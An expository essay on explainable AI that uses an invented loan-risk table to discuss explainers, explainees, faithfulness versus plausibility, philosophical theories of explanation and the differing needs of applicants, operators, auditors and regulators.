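# Explaining a Black-Box Model to a Person: Explainer, Explainee and Model

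## The three parties to an explanation

Explaining a model's output to a person means giving them information that helps them understand why a computer system produced a particular result, or how it produces results in general. Banks, hospitals and courts use such systems in decisions about people, and many of these systems are too complicated or too closely guarded for those people to follow. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that tries to make AI systems understandable.

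A small loan model with invented figures helps define the terms. An applicant can differ from a reference applicant in three ways: low income (L), high debt (D) and a missed payment (M). The model gives a risk of default for each combination, and the lender declines anyone whose risk is 42 per cent or above.

| Applicant's faults | Default risk (%) | Lender's decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | Approve |
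| L | 20 | Approve |
| D | 20 | Approve |
| M | 30 | Approve |
| L and D | 50 | Decline |
| L and M | 40 | Approve |
| D and M | 40 | Approve |
| L, D and M | 70 | Decline |

Consider an applicant with all three faults. The model's output is 70, the lender declines, and the applicant wants to know why.

The *model* is the system whose output needs explaining, in this case the table. The *explainer* produces and gives the explanation, and may be a loan officer, a program that drafts refusal letters or an AI model that answers questions in a chat window. The *explainee* is the person who receives it, here the applicant, though a bank employee or a regulator may want an explanation of the same output for other purposes. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) similarly describes the minimal case as one in which an explainer gives an explainee information about some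 matter of interest, the *explanandum*. It adds that the system that explains and the system it explains can be separate, as in its running example, where a smart-home app explains the behaviour of a coffee machine.

One model has many explananda, and explaining one can mislead a person who asked about another. A complete answer to "why 70?" has to mention the missed payment, the low income and the high debt, because without the missed payment alone the risk would be 50, and without the low income alone or the high debt alone it would be 40. An answer to "why declined?" only has to explain why the risk is above the 42 per cent line. The missed payment adds 20 points to the score but doesn't change the decision, because the lender would still decline at 50. A normal income or a modest debt would bring the risk down to 40, and the lender would approve. An applicant who hears only which factors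 raised the score could spend a year repairing a payment record and then be refused again.

### Black boxes and readable models

A *black box* is a model whose workings a given observer cannot follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives two causes: the model is too complicated for any human to comprehend, or it is proprietary. The loan table is a proprietary black box to an applicant who has seen only the refusal letter, and the lender could fix this by publishing the table's eight rows. Publication would help little with a complicated model, since a table with thirty yes-or-no features instead of three would have more than a billion rows. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), discussing Rudin, points out that complexity makes a model opaque to everyone, while secrecy makes it opaque only to people without access.

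Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks. Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms*, adds technical illiteracy as a separate source of opacity, since a person may have full access to a model but lack the training to read it. Whether a model is a black box therefore depends on who is examining it. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, builds a framework on this point, using the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, by which a system is opaque to a particular agent at a particular time if that agent does not know all the elements that matter for explaining it. Which elements matter varies with the agent's job. Zednik's example is also a loan-risk system. The bank teller needs to know what kind of data to enter and which output to pass on, whereas the engineer needs to know about the internal variables that turn the data into the output. Even the engineer may be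 unable to explain an output. Developers of a neural network can usually inspect every numerical parameter, but the parameters interact in such complicated ways that knowing their values is not enough to know why the network produced a given output.

Explanations also differ in scope. A *local* explanation concerns a single output, such as this applicant's 70. A *global* explanation concerns the model's behaviour as a whole. A complete global explanation of the loan model is that it starts from 10 and adds 10 for low income, 10 for high debt and 20 for a missed payment, plus another 20 if low income and high debt occur together. This rule reproduces all eight figures. It also shows that high debt adds 10 points for a person with a normal income and 30 for a person with a low one, which no single case reveals.

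The loan model is *readable*, meaning its form is simple enough for a person to follow the calculation. A more complicated model needs a *post-hoc explanation*, one derived after the model is finished. A common method is to fit a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Rudin objects that if the simple model matched the complicated one perfectly, nobody would need the complicated one, so in practice the imitation must be wrong somewhere. An imitation that agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time is wrong in the other 10 per cent of cases, and the person relying on it cannot tell which cases those are.

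Her other objection is more fundamental, because it applies even where the outputs agree. Models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again mostly rely on age and criminal history, which both correlate with race in the data Rudin has examined. An imitation could therefore use race to reproduce the predictions fairly well, and suggest that a person got a high score for being black, even though the original model has no race variable. The loan table allows a milder version of the same mistake. The rule "decline anyone with low income and high debt" gives the right decision in all eight rows, but it leaves out the missed payment, which the model uses in every score. Rudin would prefer to call such a rule a summary of predictions and reserve "explanation" for an account of what the model computes.

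Rudin's remedy is to use readable models for high-stakes decisions in the first place. Her case rests on the empirical claim that readable models need not be less accurate. She compares a three-rule model, based on age and the number of past crimes, with COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict re-arrest. COMPAS takes in more than 130 factors, yet Rudin reports that the two are equally accurate. In her project on failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Gunning and Aha (2019) take the opposing view in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, an account of a research programme run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). They see an inherent tension between performance and explainability, and illustrate it with a graph they call notional. Rudin criticises an earlier printing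 of that graph because it is not based on data.

Rudin's evidence comes mainly from structured data with meaningful features, which is what a lender has, and she grants that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision. This narrows the disagreement, since post-hoc explanation is harder to avoid for images and language. However, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that calling a design "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs checking like any other. Their example is attention, the mechanism by which a language network weights the words of its input. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation until several studies in 2019 cast doubt on whether they reflected the network's reasoning.

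### Faithfulness and plausibility

Those studies questioned *faithfulness*, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg separate it from *plausibility*, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Suppose the loan officer writes, "We declined your application because of your missed payment." The applicant will probably believe it. A missed payment is a familiar reason for refusing credit, and of the faults in the table, it raises the risk most on its own. But the lender would have declined this applicant even without the missed payment, so the explanation is plausible but unfaithful.

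An explanation can also preserve information about the model without being understandable to a person. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses systems in which one component turns a language model's internal activity into text and another rebuilds the activity from that text. In principle, each word could come to stand for some direction in the model's internal space, so that the second component could decode the text perfectly but no human could understand it.

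Jacovi and Goldberg regard the plausible but unfaithful explanation as the more dangerous of the two failures. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. The judge has no way to notice the error. Asking people to rate explanations does not help, because a person who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need an explanation, so the ratings measure only plausibility.

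Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation shorter than the model loses information, so a critic can always find an input on which it fails. They propose asking instead how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. The proposal is sensible, but it requires a scale, and researchers have not agreed on one. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers cannot directly observe a model's decision process, so they test faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Anyone can check an explanation against all eight rows of the loan table, but no equivalent check is possible for a large language model.

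### Three relations and the disciplines that study them

Faithfulness concerns the relation between the explainer and the model. An explanation can also fail between the explainer and the explainee. The loan officer may understand the table correctly but still write to the applicant about "an adverse interaction between income and leverage". The third possible failure is between the explainee and the model. The applicant may understand the whole letter but be unable to work out whether paying off the debt would lead to an approval next year. The three relations require different kinds of evidence, and different disciplines have developed to study them.

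| Relation | Disciplines | Typical methods |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer and model | Machine learning, statistics | Changing inputs and recording outputs; fitting a simple model to imitate a complex one; inspecting a network's internal activity |
| Explainer and explainee | Linguistics, education, human-computer interaction | Analysing transcripts of explanations; studies of tutoring; trials of interfaces |
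| Explainee and model | Psychology, human factors, decision research | Asking people to predict outputs; interviews about how they think the model works; experiments on decisions made with its advice |

Several authors describe these relations in different terms. In *GFGE* (2026), an analyst reads evidence about a model through one framework and gives an account to a recipient, who reads it through another. The recipient can therefore misread the account even if the analyst read the evidence correctly. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) uses a distinction from Miller's 2019 survey between a social process, in which the explainer passes information to the explainee, and a cognitive process, in which the explainee works out the best cause from that information. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*,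 also include the explainee's resulting action in their definition of an explanation system.

The relations should be kept apart because success in one can hide failure in another. Jacovi and Goldberg give the extreme case of a program that highlights the words that supposedly drove a model's output. When the model is right, the program highlights random meaningful words, and when the model is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. Users soon learn to accept outputs with sensible-looking highlights and reject those with odd ones, so their decisions improve, even though the highlights bear no relation to what the model computed. A researcher who measured only the users' decisions would conclude that the program was a good explainer.

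*A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Madumal and Sonenberg, 2019) studies how explainers and explainees talk to each other. Madumal and Sonenberg coded the components of 398 explanation dialogues, built a formal model of how such dialogues run, and tested it on 101 dialogues between 14 participants and a software agent. *Mama Always Had a Way of Explaining Things So I Could Understand* (Wachsmuth and Alshomary, 2022) presents a collection of dialogues for a similar purpose, drawing on the view that explainer and explainee construct a successful explanation together. Research on the explainee and the model centres on the *mental model*, a person's working picture of how a system behaves. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a literature review for the DARPA programme, recommends a technique from a 2001 study of web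 search. In that study, Muramatsu and Pratt showed people search queries and asked them to predict the results and give their reasons.

Philosophy and law are relevant to all three relations. Philosophers ask what makes a piece of information an explanation, and lawyers ask what an institution owes to a person whose case it has decided using a model.

### From expert systems to language models

Computer programs that explain their conclusions date from the 1970s. One of them, MYCIN, diagnosed bacterial infections using if-then rules that its developers had taken from medical experts. When it asked for information, the physician could type WHY to see the rule that called for it, and HOW to see what supported an earlier conclusion. In a sample session in *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues), the user types WHY after a question about whether the patient caught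 the infection in hospital, and the program displays a rule that uses the answer to classify the organism. Such displays were close to what the program did, but they often failed to satisfy physicians. One rule linked living in California's San Joaquin Valley to fungal infection, but Mueller and colleagues note that the program held no information about why. By the mid-1980s researchers had concluded that replaying a program's steps was not enough, and they turned to dialogue and to tailoring explanations to the user. Interest then waned along with expert systems, and Mueller and colleagues call the period from the early 1990s to the early 2010s an "explainability winter". Interest revived when machine learning produced successful models that their own developers often did not understand. DARPA launched its four-year programme in May 2017. Eleven teams worked on explainable models and on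 interfaces for presenting explanations, and another worked on the psychology of explanation, a division close to the three relations above. Language models have since complicated the scheme, because they can write fluent explanations of their own answers and so act as both model and explainer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) judges these *self-explanations* to be highly plausible but questionably faithful, partly because a language model generates the explanation by the same process as the answer, without access to a record of how it produced the answer.

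## What counts as explaining an output to a person

A copy of the loan table is a perfectly faithful account of the model, but an applicant who asks why the lender refused the loan may not consider eight rows of figures an answer. Philosophers have long disagreed about what makes true information an explanation. Their theories were mostly meant for natural science but apply to the loan with little adjustment. Depending on the theory, different facts can explain the refusal.

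### Laws, causes and questions

The modern discussion starts with Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, who argued in 1948 that an explanation is a kind of deduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* lists their conditions. What is being explained must follow logically from the premises, the premises must be true, and at least one of them must be a law of nature without which the deduction would fail. For example, we can explain where Mars will be next year by deducing it from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and Mars's present position and velocity.

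The loan fits the pattern. The model's general rule takes the place of the law, the applicant's three faults are the particular conditions, and the risk of 70 and the refusal follow. Unlike a law of nature, the rule holds for only one lender, and only until that lender changes it. But it is more than an accidental truth, because it also covers people who have never applied. Hempel's example of an accidental truth was that all the members of a certain school board were bald, which does not explain why any one of them was.

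A more serious problem is that a sound deduction may explain nothing. The philosopher Wesley Salmon imagined a man, John Jones, who regularly takes birth control pills. No man who takes these pills gets pregnant, so it follows that Jones won't, but the pills are not the reason. The loan officer could make the same mistake by writing, "We decline everyone with a low income, a high debt and a missed payment, and you have all three." The statement is true and the refusal follows from it, but the missed payment is as irrelevant as the pills, because the lender would decline the applicant without it.

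A deduction can also run from effect to cause without explaining the cause. The height of a flagpole and the angle of the sun explain the length of its shadow. One can also deduce the height from the shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Similarly, only one row of the loan table contains a 70, so anyone who sees that score can deduce that the applicant missed a payment, but the score doesn't explain why the applicant missed it.

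A common diagnosis is that these deductions fail because they do not cite causes. David Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, held that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. This standard is generous, since information about the job the applicant lost, the engineer who fitted the model or the manager who set the line at 42 per cent would count as explaining the refusal. Woodward (1997) is more demanding and holds that an explanation should show how the outcome would change if the conditions changed. Changing the debt entry alone would reverse the refusal, but changing the payment entry alone would not, so Woodward's test shows that the payment entry is the idle premise in the loan officer's letter.

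Such changes show what affects the model's output but not what makes people default, since a model may learn that people with high debts default more often without any information about why. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, think XAI researchers use the word "cause" too loosely and would reserve it for findings from models that represent causes explicitly.

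Bas van Fraassen objected in 1980 that earlier theories treated explanation as a relation between a theory and a fact and left out the context in which someone asks for an explanation. On his account, a why-question has three parts. The *topic* is the fact in question, the *contrast class* is the set of alternatives the questioner has in mind, and the *relevance relation* determines what sort of reason would be an answer. Suppose the topic is that the lender declined this application. If the contrast is approval and the questioner wants to know which entries mattered, the answer is low income combined with high debt. If the contrast is with last year, when the same lender approved the same person, the answer is whatever has changed since. If the questioner wants to know the purpose of the decision, the answer may be that the lender keeps its line at 42 per cent to limit its losses.

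Philip Kitcher and Salmon replied that van Fraassen puts no limit on the relevance relation. Someone could define a relation of "astral influence" and explain the time of a person's death by the positions of the stars. A defender can say that current science rules out such relations, but then it is mostly the science, not van Fraassen's theory, that separates good explanations from bad ones. The loan is an easier case. If the question is about the model, a reason is relevant only if changing it would change the output, which is Woodward's test. We can therefore use van Fraassen's theory to identify the question and Woodward's to check the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that traditional theories can readily accept that people's interests determine what they want explained.

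Naik and Turán (2020), in *Explanation from Specification*, turn van Fraassen's theory into a procedure for designing software. The user specifies the relevance relation, and the programmer builds an explainer to match. A chemist whose neural network classifies molecules might specify that an explanation must be part of the molecule. In the formal version that Naik and Turán adopt, an answer must be valid and plausible given the user's background knowledge. They note that this version involves no notion of truth, whereas van Fraassen's own rules require the answer to be true.

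### Fact and foil

Peter Lipton worked out in detail how changing the contrast changes the answer. He called the event that happened the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*. His *difference condition* is that an explanation must cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the foil. In *Making a Difference*, he asks why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis, a late complication of syphilis. Smith's syphilis explains this if Jones never had syphilis. If both men had it, it is still a cause of Smith's paresis, but it doesn't explain why he developed paresis and Jones didn't.

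Lewis had proposed a slightly different rule, that an explanation should cite a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil. He explained why he visited Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979 by citing the invitation from Monash. Lipton pointed out that under this rule the invitation would explain the choice even if Oxford had also invited Lewis, because an invitation to Monash would never cause a visit to Oxford. The difference condition avoids this mistake because an invitation from Oxford would be the counterpart to the one from Monash.

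Suppose the applicant has a neighbour with a low income and a missed payment, whose risk is 40 and who gets the loan. The applicant's high debt explains why the lender treated them differently, and the low income does not, because they both have one. Another neighbour has a high debt and a missed payment, and also gets a loan. The applicant's low income explains the difference between those two decisions. Both explanations are correct, and the missed payment doesn't matter in either comparison.

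The same reasoning explains why the applicant's two questions have different answers. "Why 70 and not 50?" has a single foil, the same applicant with a clean record, so the answer is the missed payment. The answer to "Why declined and not approved?" is the income and the debt, but the foil is less definite, since six of the eight rows end in approval and they differ from the applicant's row in different ways. Lipton leaves open what an explanation requires when fact and foil differ in several respects. A neighbour with no faults is therefore a poor foil, because it differs from the applicant in missed payment, income and debt, and the comparison doesn't show which of them led to the decline.

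Lipton also concedes that his condition works smoothly only when there are two actual cases to compare. An applicant usually cares about one case and wants to know what would have been different if the lender had approved it. Reasoning backwards from a changed outcome to changed causes is much vaguer than reasoning forwards, because the income might have been normal, the debt modest, or the lender's line higher. Lipton suggests that people who name an actual foil, such as a neighbour, are often using it as a substitute for this imagined version of the same case. The substitute is less necessary with a computer model, because anyone with access can change an entry and run the model again.

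The explainee's choice of foil also shows what they expected to happen, which, according to *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), gives the explainer a view of their mental model. An applicant who asks "why 70 and not 50?" has probably already accounted for the income and the debt.

### Miller's synthesis of the social sciences

Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, argued that most XAI researchers relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, although philosophers and psychologists had studied the question for decades. He surveyed more than 250 publications and concluded that explanations are contrastive, that people select from many causes when they explain something, that citing probabilities is less effective than citing causes, and that explaining is social. These conclusions rest on quite different kinds of evidence.

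The claim about contrast comes largely from philosophical argument, with support from experiments on how people explain and generalise. The most direct evidence from computing is a series of user studies by Lim and Dey, who found that people often asked "why not?" about applications that adapt to their surroundings. This shows that contrastive questions are common, but not that people request only contrastive explanations, as Miller claims. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller also cites, think that curiosity leads people to ask plain questions with no foil. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, report that the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben doubts whether causal explanations are always contrastive, and thinks that traditional theories could account for them if they were. The dispute matters little for someone writing refusal letters, because an applicant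 who asks "why was I refused?" is almost certainly comparing refusal with approval.

The evidence on selection comes mainly from experiments. Kahneman and Tversky gave people a story about a Mr Jones, who died when a teenager on drugs drove a truck into his car, and asked them to complete a sentence beginning "if only". When Mr Jones took an unusual route home, people tended to undo the choice of route. When he took his normal route but left early, they tended to undo the early departure. In a study by Girotto and colleagues, a man came home too late to save his wife after several delays, and participants overwhelmingly undid the delay he had chosen, a stop at a bar. McCloy and Byrne found that people were more likely to name socially inappropriate actions as causes.

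People with these habits would be inclined to explain the loan decision by the missed payment. Of the applicant's three faults, it looks most like a lapse, because it seems unusual, avoidable and a little disreputable. But it made no difference to the decision, so an explainer that imitated human selection could give a natural-sounding answer to the wrong question. An explainer can avoid this by applying the contrast first, which removes the missed payment from the list, and then selecting only among the remaining causes.

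Chockler and Halpern's formal measure of responsibility could help with this. It gives a cause a score of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. The refusal already depends on the low income and on the high debt, so N is 0 and each scores 1. The missed payment is not a cause and scores 0, because no set of other changes makes the refusal depend on it. If the lender declined at 40 per cent instead of 42, any two faults would be enough for a refusal. One other fault would have to be removed before the refusal depended on any particular fault, so each would score 1/2. Gerstenberg and Lagnado tested the measure on teams of people who counted triangles in images and won or lost on their joint accuracy. It predicted how the players divided responsibility better than two simpler rules did.

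Miller's argument about probabilities relies partly on examples. A student who asks why they got 50 per cent in an exam will not be satisfied to hear that most students did, because that fact needs explaining too. "We decline most people in your position" fails for the same reason. In an example from Josephson and Josephson, the fact that all the balls in a bag are red explains why someone drew a red ball, but not why that ball is red. If the lender built its table from records of past borrowers, the fact that 70 per cent of those with all three faults defaulted explains why the table contains a 70, but not why any of them defaulted.

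Philosophers disagree about whether a low probability can explain an event. Suppose the lender approves someone with a risk of 30, who then defaults. Hempel would have said this risk cannot explain the default because it is a probability below one half, whereas Salmon and Richard Jeffrey thought low probabilities could explain events. Elliott Sober argues that a hypothesis can explain why one thing happened rather than another only if it makes the first more probable than the second, so the 30 does not explain why this person defaulted rather than repaid. These views concern the borrower's behaviour, not the model's output of 30, which the model's rule explains completely.

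In experiments, people also give probability too little weight when they judge explanations. Lombrozo told participants about a patient whose symptoms could come from one disease or from several. When they weren't told how common the diseases were, they chose the single disease. Their preference for it weakened but did not disappear when they saw figures showing that the combination was more likely. People's liking for a simple explanation is therefore poor evidence that it is correct.

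Miller's claim that explanation is social draws on models of conversation, in which the explainer adapts the account to what the explainee already knows. In Hilton's example, people explain the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger by its faulty seals. They don't mention the oxygen in the air, although it is the more certain cause, because everyone takes it for granted.

Most of this research concerns how people explain ordinary events and one another's behaviour. Miller extends it to software by citing de Graaf and Malle's argument that people assign human traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect the same kind of explanation from them. This is plausible for a robot or a chatbot, but less obviously true for a credit score.

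### Definitions that mention the explainee

Software engineers have tried to include the explainee in the definition of an explainable system. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019) calls a system explainable only relative to a target group, a thing to be explained (the explanandum) and a means of explaining it. The means can be the system itself, another system or a human expert, but it must be able to produce the explanation, since one that exists only in theory helps no one. The printed table may thus make the loan model explainable to bank staff but not to applicants.

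Leue and colleagues compare several such definitions, including one Köhl and colleagues published in 2019, and propose two of their own. Sokol and Flach describe explainability as a process of reasoning.

| Definition | What the explanation does | For whom | Is correctness a separate condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Köhl and colleagues | Makes the person understand one aspect of the explanandum in a given context | Any representative of a target group | No |
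| Leue and colleagues, first version | Contributes to understanding the explanandum, with a stated goal | A representative of a target group | No |
| Leue and colleagues, revised version | Contributes measurably to understanding | A representative of a target group | Yes, the information must be provably correct |
| Sokol and Flach | Leads to understanding through reasoning about transparent insights into the model | An explainee with particular background knowledge | No |

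The difference between "makes" and "contributes" affects which statements count as explanations. "Your debt was too high for your income" tells an applicant something useful, but many people would still not know whether a higher income alone would have been enough. Leue and colleagues would count the sentence as an explanation, but Köhl and colleagues would not, because their definition requires an explanation to work for any representative of the group, meaning a person with only the knowledge and abilities typical of it. Their definition also specifies which aspect is being explained, so a letter can fully explain the decision without explaining the score.

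According to Sokol and Flach, either party can do the reasoning. The lender can give the applicant the table and let them work out that the missed payment made no difference to the decision, or the loan officer can work it out and tell them. The table is equally transparent in both cases, but the applicant has less to work out in the second. The same document can therefore be an explanation for an accountant but leave someone else confused.

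All four definitions depend on the word "understand", which is hard to define. Leue and colleagues adopt the proposal that understanding something means having one or more understanding-related abilities. These range from recognising content to designing something with it, so a person could qualify just by recognising content. Sokol and Flach set a higher standard by separating understanding from knowledge. A student can memorise a textbook and pass the exam without being able to solve a related problem. Similarly, an applicant may be able to repeat the refusal letter, but one who understands it can work out what the lender would do once the debt is gone. Sokol and Flach suggest testing for this with questions, as teachers do. Asking people whether they understand would not be enough, because they often overestimate their understanding, an error psychologists call the illusion of explanatory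 depth.

### Truth or understanding

Leue and colleagues added the condition of correctness partly because of their example of an emergency vehicle driver who asks a traffic system how to cross a junction quickly and safely. They think the condition can be met because engineers build such systems from models, and an explainer can deduce its explanations from them. This is true of the loan table but much less clear for a neural network, because its behaviour comes from training and there may be no specification to deduce an explanation from.

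Definitions that don't explicitly require an explanation to be true may still imply that requirement, depending on what understanding is. If nobody can understand a loan refusal by believing something false about it, then any account that makes a person understand must be true in the respects that matter, and the definitions with and without the explicit requirement agree. But if understanding is an ability, such as being able to predict the lender's decisions, a false account might provide it.

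The plausible but unfaithful letter that blames the missed payment leads the applicant to expect approval once the payment record is clean, so it fails on either view. The two views disagree about a letter that reads, "We give one point for a low income and one for a high debt, and we decline anyone with two points." The model has no points, but anyone who believed this letter would predict every decision correctly. Hempel and Oppenheim would reject it for its false premise, while someone who asks only for the ability to predict decisions could accept it.

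If the lender moved its line from 42 per cent to 35, it would start to decline people with a missed payment and either of the other faults, because their risk is 40. A reader of the points letter would have no reason to expect this. Mittelstadt and colleagues think that most XAI methods produce simplified accounts of this sort, which they compare to scientific models. Newtonian physics is accurate enough for most engineering but breaks down at very large and very small scales. It does little harm because engineers know where it fails. Lay people usually don't know where a simplified account of a black box fails, so Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that it may mislead them. By this standard, the points letter would be acceptable if the lender added a note that it describes decisions at the present line, not the risk scores.

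This weakens one part of Rudin's case for readable models, her objection that a simple imitation must be wrong somewhere. The points letter is wrong in places, but an error is less dangerous when the reader knows its limits. Mittelstadt and colleagues also draw attention to post-hoc explanations that do not imitate the model. "With a modest debt your risk would have been 40, and we would have approved the loan" is true, and the lender can verify it by running the model, however complicated it is. Rudin's argument about inaccurate imitations does not apply to this kind of explanation. However, it describes only one alternative, which may not be one the applicant cares about.

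Sokol and Flach agree with Rudin that accuracy and explainability are not inherently incompatible, but they point out that a decision tree, a common type of readable model, stops being explanatory as it grows, because people can no longer follow its structure. An algorithm then has to find the part that matters, such as a neighbouring branch with a different outcome, so the reader depends on an explainer again. Even a small tree can mislead people. Sokol and Flach cite work by Bell and colleagues in which people without technical training took the feature at the top of a tree to be the most important one. If a lender drew the loan table as a tree with the missed payment at the top, every branch would be correct, but some applicants would conclude that the missed payment was the main reason for the refusal. Rudin's argument remains strong where the explainee is an auditor or an engineer who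 can check the whole model, but applicants may need an explanation even when the model is readable.

In an experiment that Miller describes, Kulesza and colleagues explained song recommendations to listeners, varying how correct the explanations were and how many of the underlying causes they covered. Explanations that were both correct and complete produced the best mental models but required more effort from listeners. Completeness mattered more than correctness, and complete but partly incorrect explanations improved listeners' mental models while reducing their trust. The incorrect explanations came from simplified versions of the recommender, so the experiment supports simplifying explanations but not inventing reasons.

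Miller suggests at one point that a less likely but more convincing explanation may be better if the aim is to get people to act in a positive way. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that an explainer who chooses explanations for their effect can discourage people from contesting a decision. A lender that blamed the missed payment would probably face fewer complaints, and the applicant would have no reason to check the income and debt figures that decided the case.

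## Who fills each role and what each wants

The loan officer who writes the refusal letter (the explainer) works for the lender, and the applicant who reads it (the explainee) may want to challenge the lender. The letter's contents therefore depend on how much the explainer can find out about the model, who controls the explainer, and what the explainee wants to do next.

### Explainers, their access and their interests

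One common explainer is a separate algorithm that probes the finished model. For a loan application, it submits altered versions, records the model's outputs and reports which entries mattered. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, point out that such algorithms need access to the model's decision function, and that some also need the training data. The algorithm has no interests of its own, but someone, usually the lender, has to choose it and set its parameters.

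A human intermediary often knows less about the model than the algorithm can extract from it. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) describes a lender whose customer-facing staff enter the data and pass on the decision, while senior staff set the rule that turns a score into a decision. A loan officer there may see "70, decline" and not know why the cutoff is 42. A doctor who uses a diagnostic model may have no better access, but has a professional duty to the patient. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) cites interviews in which clinicians wanted to know which clinically relevant features a model had used, so that they could understand the prediction themselves before explaining it to a patient. The doctor is an explainee before becoming an explainer, and will pass on any misunderstanding to the patient.

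The model can also explain itself. A readable model does this when someone displays its calculation, and a language model writes a self-explanation. The company that trained the language model and the business that deploys it both influence what the self-explanation contains. The business could, for example, instruct the model to mention only approved reasons.

Another AI model can also do the explaining. *Explainability in Context* (Bello, Bello and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework in which a language model turns technical explanations into plain language for people without expertise. If the language model receives only the technical explanation, it cannot detect where that explanation misdescribes the loan model. An applicant could also paste the refusal letter into a chatbot of their own choosing. That chatbot would be independent of the lender, but its only information about the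 decision would be the letter. Explainers who can examine the loan model usually depend on the lender, so access and independence tend to conflict.

### Explainees and their aims

Tomsett and colleagues sort people by their relation to the system. *Creators* build or own it, *operators* give it inputs and receive its outputs, and *executors* make decisions with its help. *Decision-subjects* are the people those decisions affect, *data-subjects* are the people whose personal data was used to train it, and *examiners* audit or investigate it. One person can have several roles. A driver using a route-planning app is operator, executor and decision-subject. In a loan decision, these roles are split among the loan officer, the senior managers and the applicant.

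In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) describe how an explanation is supposed to help any of these people. It gives them information that helps them understand the system, and this understanding helps satisfy their aims. The context affects both steps, and either can fail. One applicant may not understand the letter, while another may understand that a normal income would have led to approval but have no way of earning more. Langer and colleagues also distinguish between satisfying an aim and being able to tell whether it is satisfied. A regulator who studies the loan table and finds the model unfair has learned something useful, but the model is no fairer than before.

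There is little evidence that explanations satisfy people's aims. Langer and colleagues reviewed more than 100 publications that call for explainable systems. They list 78 that link explanation to well-calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the system can do. Of these, 67 did not test the link. Of the 11 that did, two found clear support, three had mixed results and six were inconclusive.

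The people with an interest in the loan model need quite different information about it.

| Explainee | Aim | Useful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Find and correct faults in the model | Low income and high debt together add 20 points beyond their separate effects, and these are the past loans behind that figure |
| Operator (the loan officer) | Enter the right data and answer the applicant's questions | This refusal depended on the income and debt entries, so check both before sending the letter |
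| Decision subject (the applicant) | Get a loan later, or contest the refusal | With a normal income or a modest debt we would have approved the loan, but a clean payment record alone would not have been enough |
| Auditor | Check that this lender's decisions and letters match its model | All eight rows, the 42 per cent line, and the model as it was on the day of the decision |
| Regulator | Check that lenders obey the law | How the model affects different groups of applicants, and how the lender selects the reasons in its letters |

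Tomsett and colleagues, who class both auditors and regulators as examiners, note that anyone investigating a past decision needs the explanation the system gave at the time, or a system that can reproduce it exactly. If the lender has since moved its cutoff from 42 per cent to 35, running today's model could give the wrong reason for last year's refusal. Meeting this requirement can take a lot of resources, especially for models that update continuously.

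Past borrowers whose records are in the training data may want the lender to delete those records, and to know what effect that would have. Deletion immediately changes a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts from the most similar past cases, but it doesn't change a neural network until someone retrains it.

### What role labels leave out

Suresh and colleagues object that such labels don't separate what people know from what they want. Calling both doctors and patients "consumers" of a model hides the difference in their medical knowledge. People in different roles can also share an aim. For example, a lawyer, a judge or an activist may want to contest a loan decision as much as the applicant does.

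Suresh and colleagues instead describe each person's knowledge separately from their needs. Knowledge can be formal (as in a textbook), instrumental (from using tools) or personal (from experience). It can concern machine learning, the wider social setting, or the field that the data describe. Needs range from long-term goals of understanding and trust, through objectives such as debugging a model or contesting a decision, to immediate tasks such as judging whether one prediction is reliable.

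Loan applicants can help the developer debug the system. An applicant who knows nothing about machine learning may know that the high debt on file belongs to somebody else, an error the developer cannot see in the table. An explanation that shows applicants the data the lender used would therefore help to correct the system as well as inform them.

Suresh and colleagues go further and consider a loan explanation incomplete if it omits the social background. Their example is redlining, the practice of refusing credit to people in certain neighbourhoods, often because of race. Redlining can explain disparities in the data. Bordt and colleagues observe that an explanation algorithm can refer only to what is represented in the data and the model. The loan table has no entry for neighbourhood or history, so no algorithm that probes it could supply this background. The background is important to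 a regulator deciding whether lenders should use such a model, but it does not help an applicant decide what to change before applying again.

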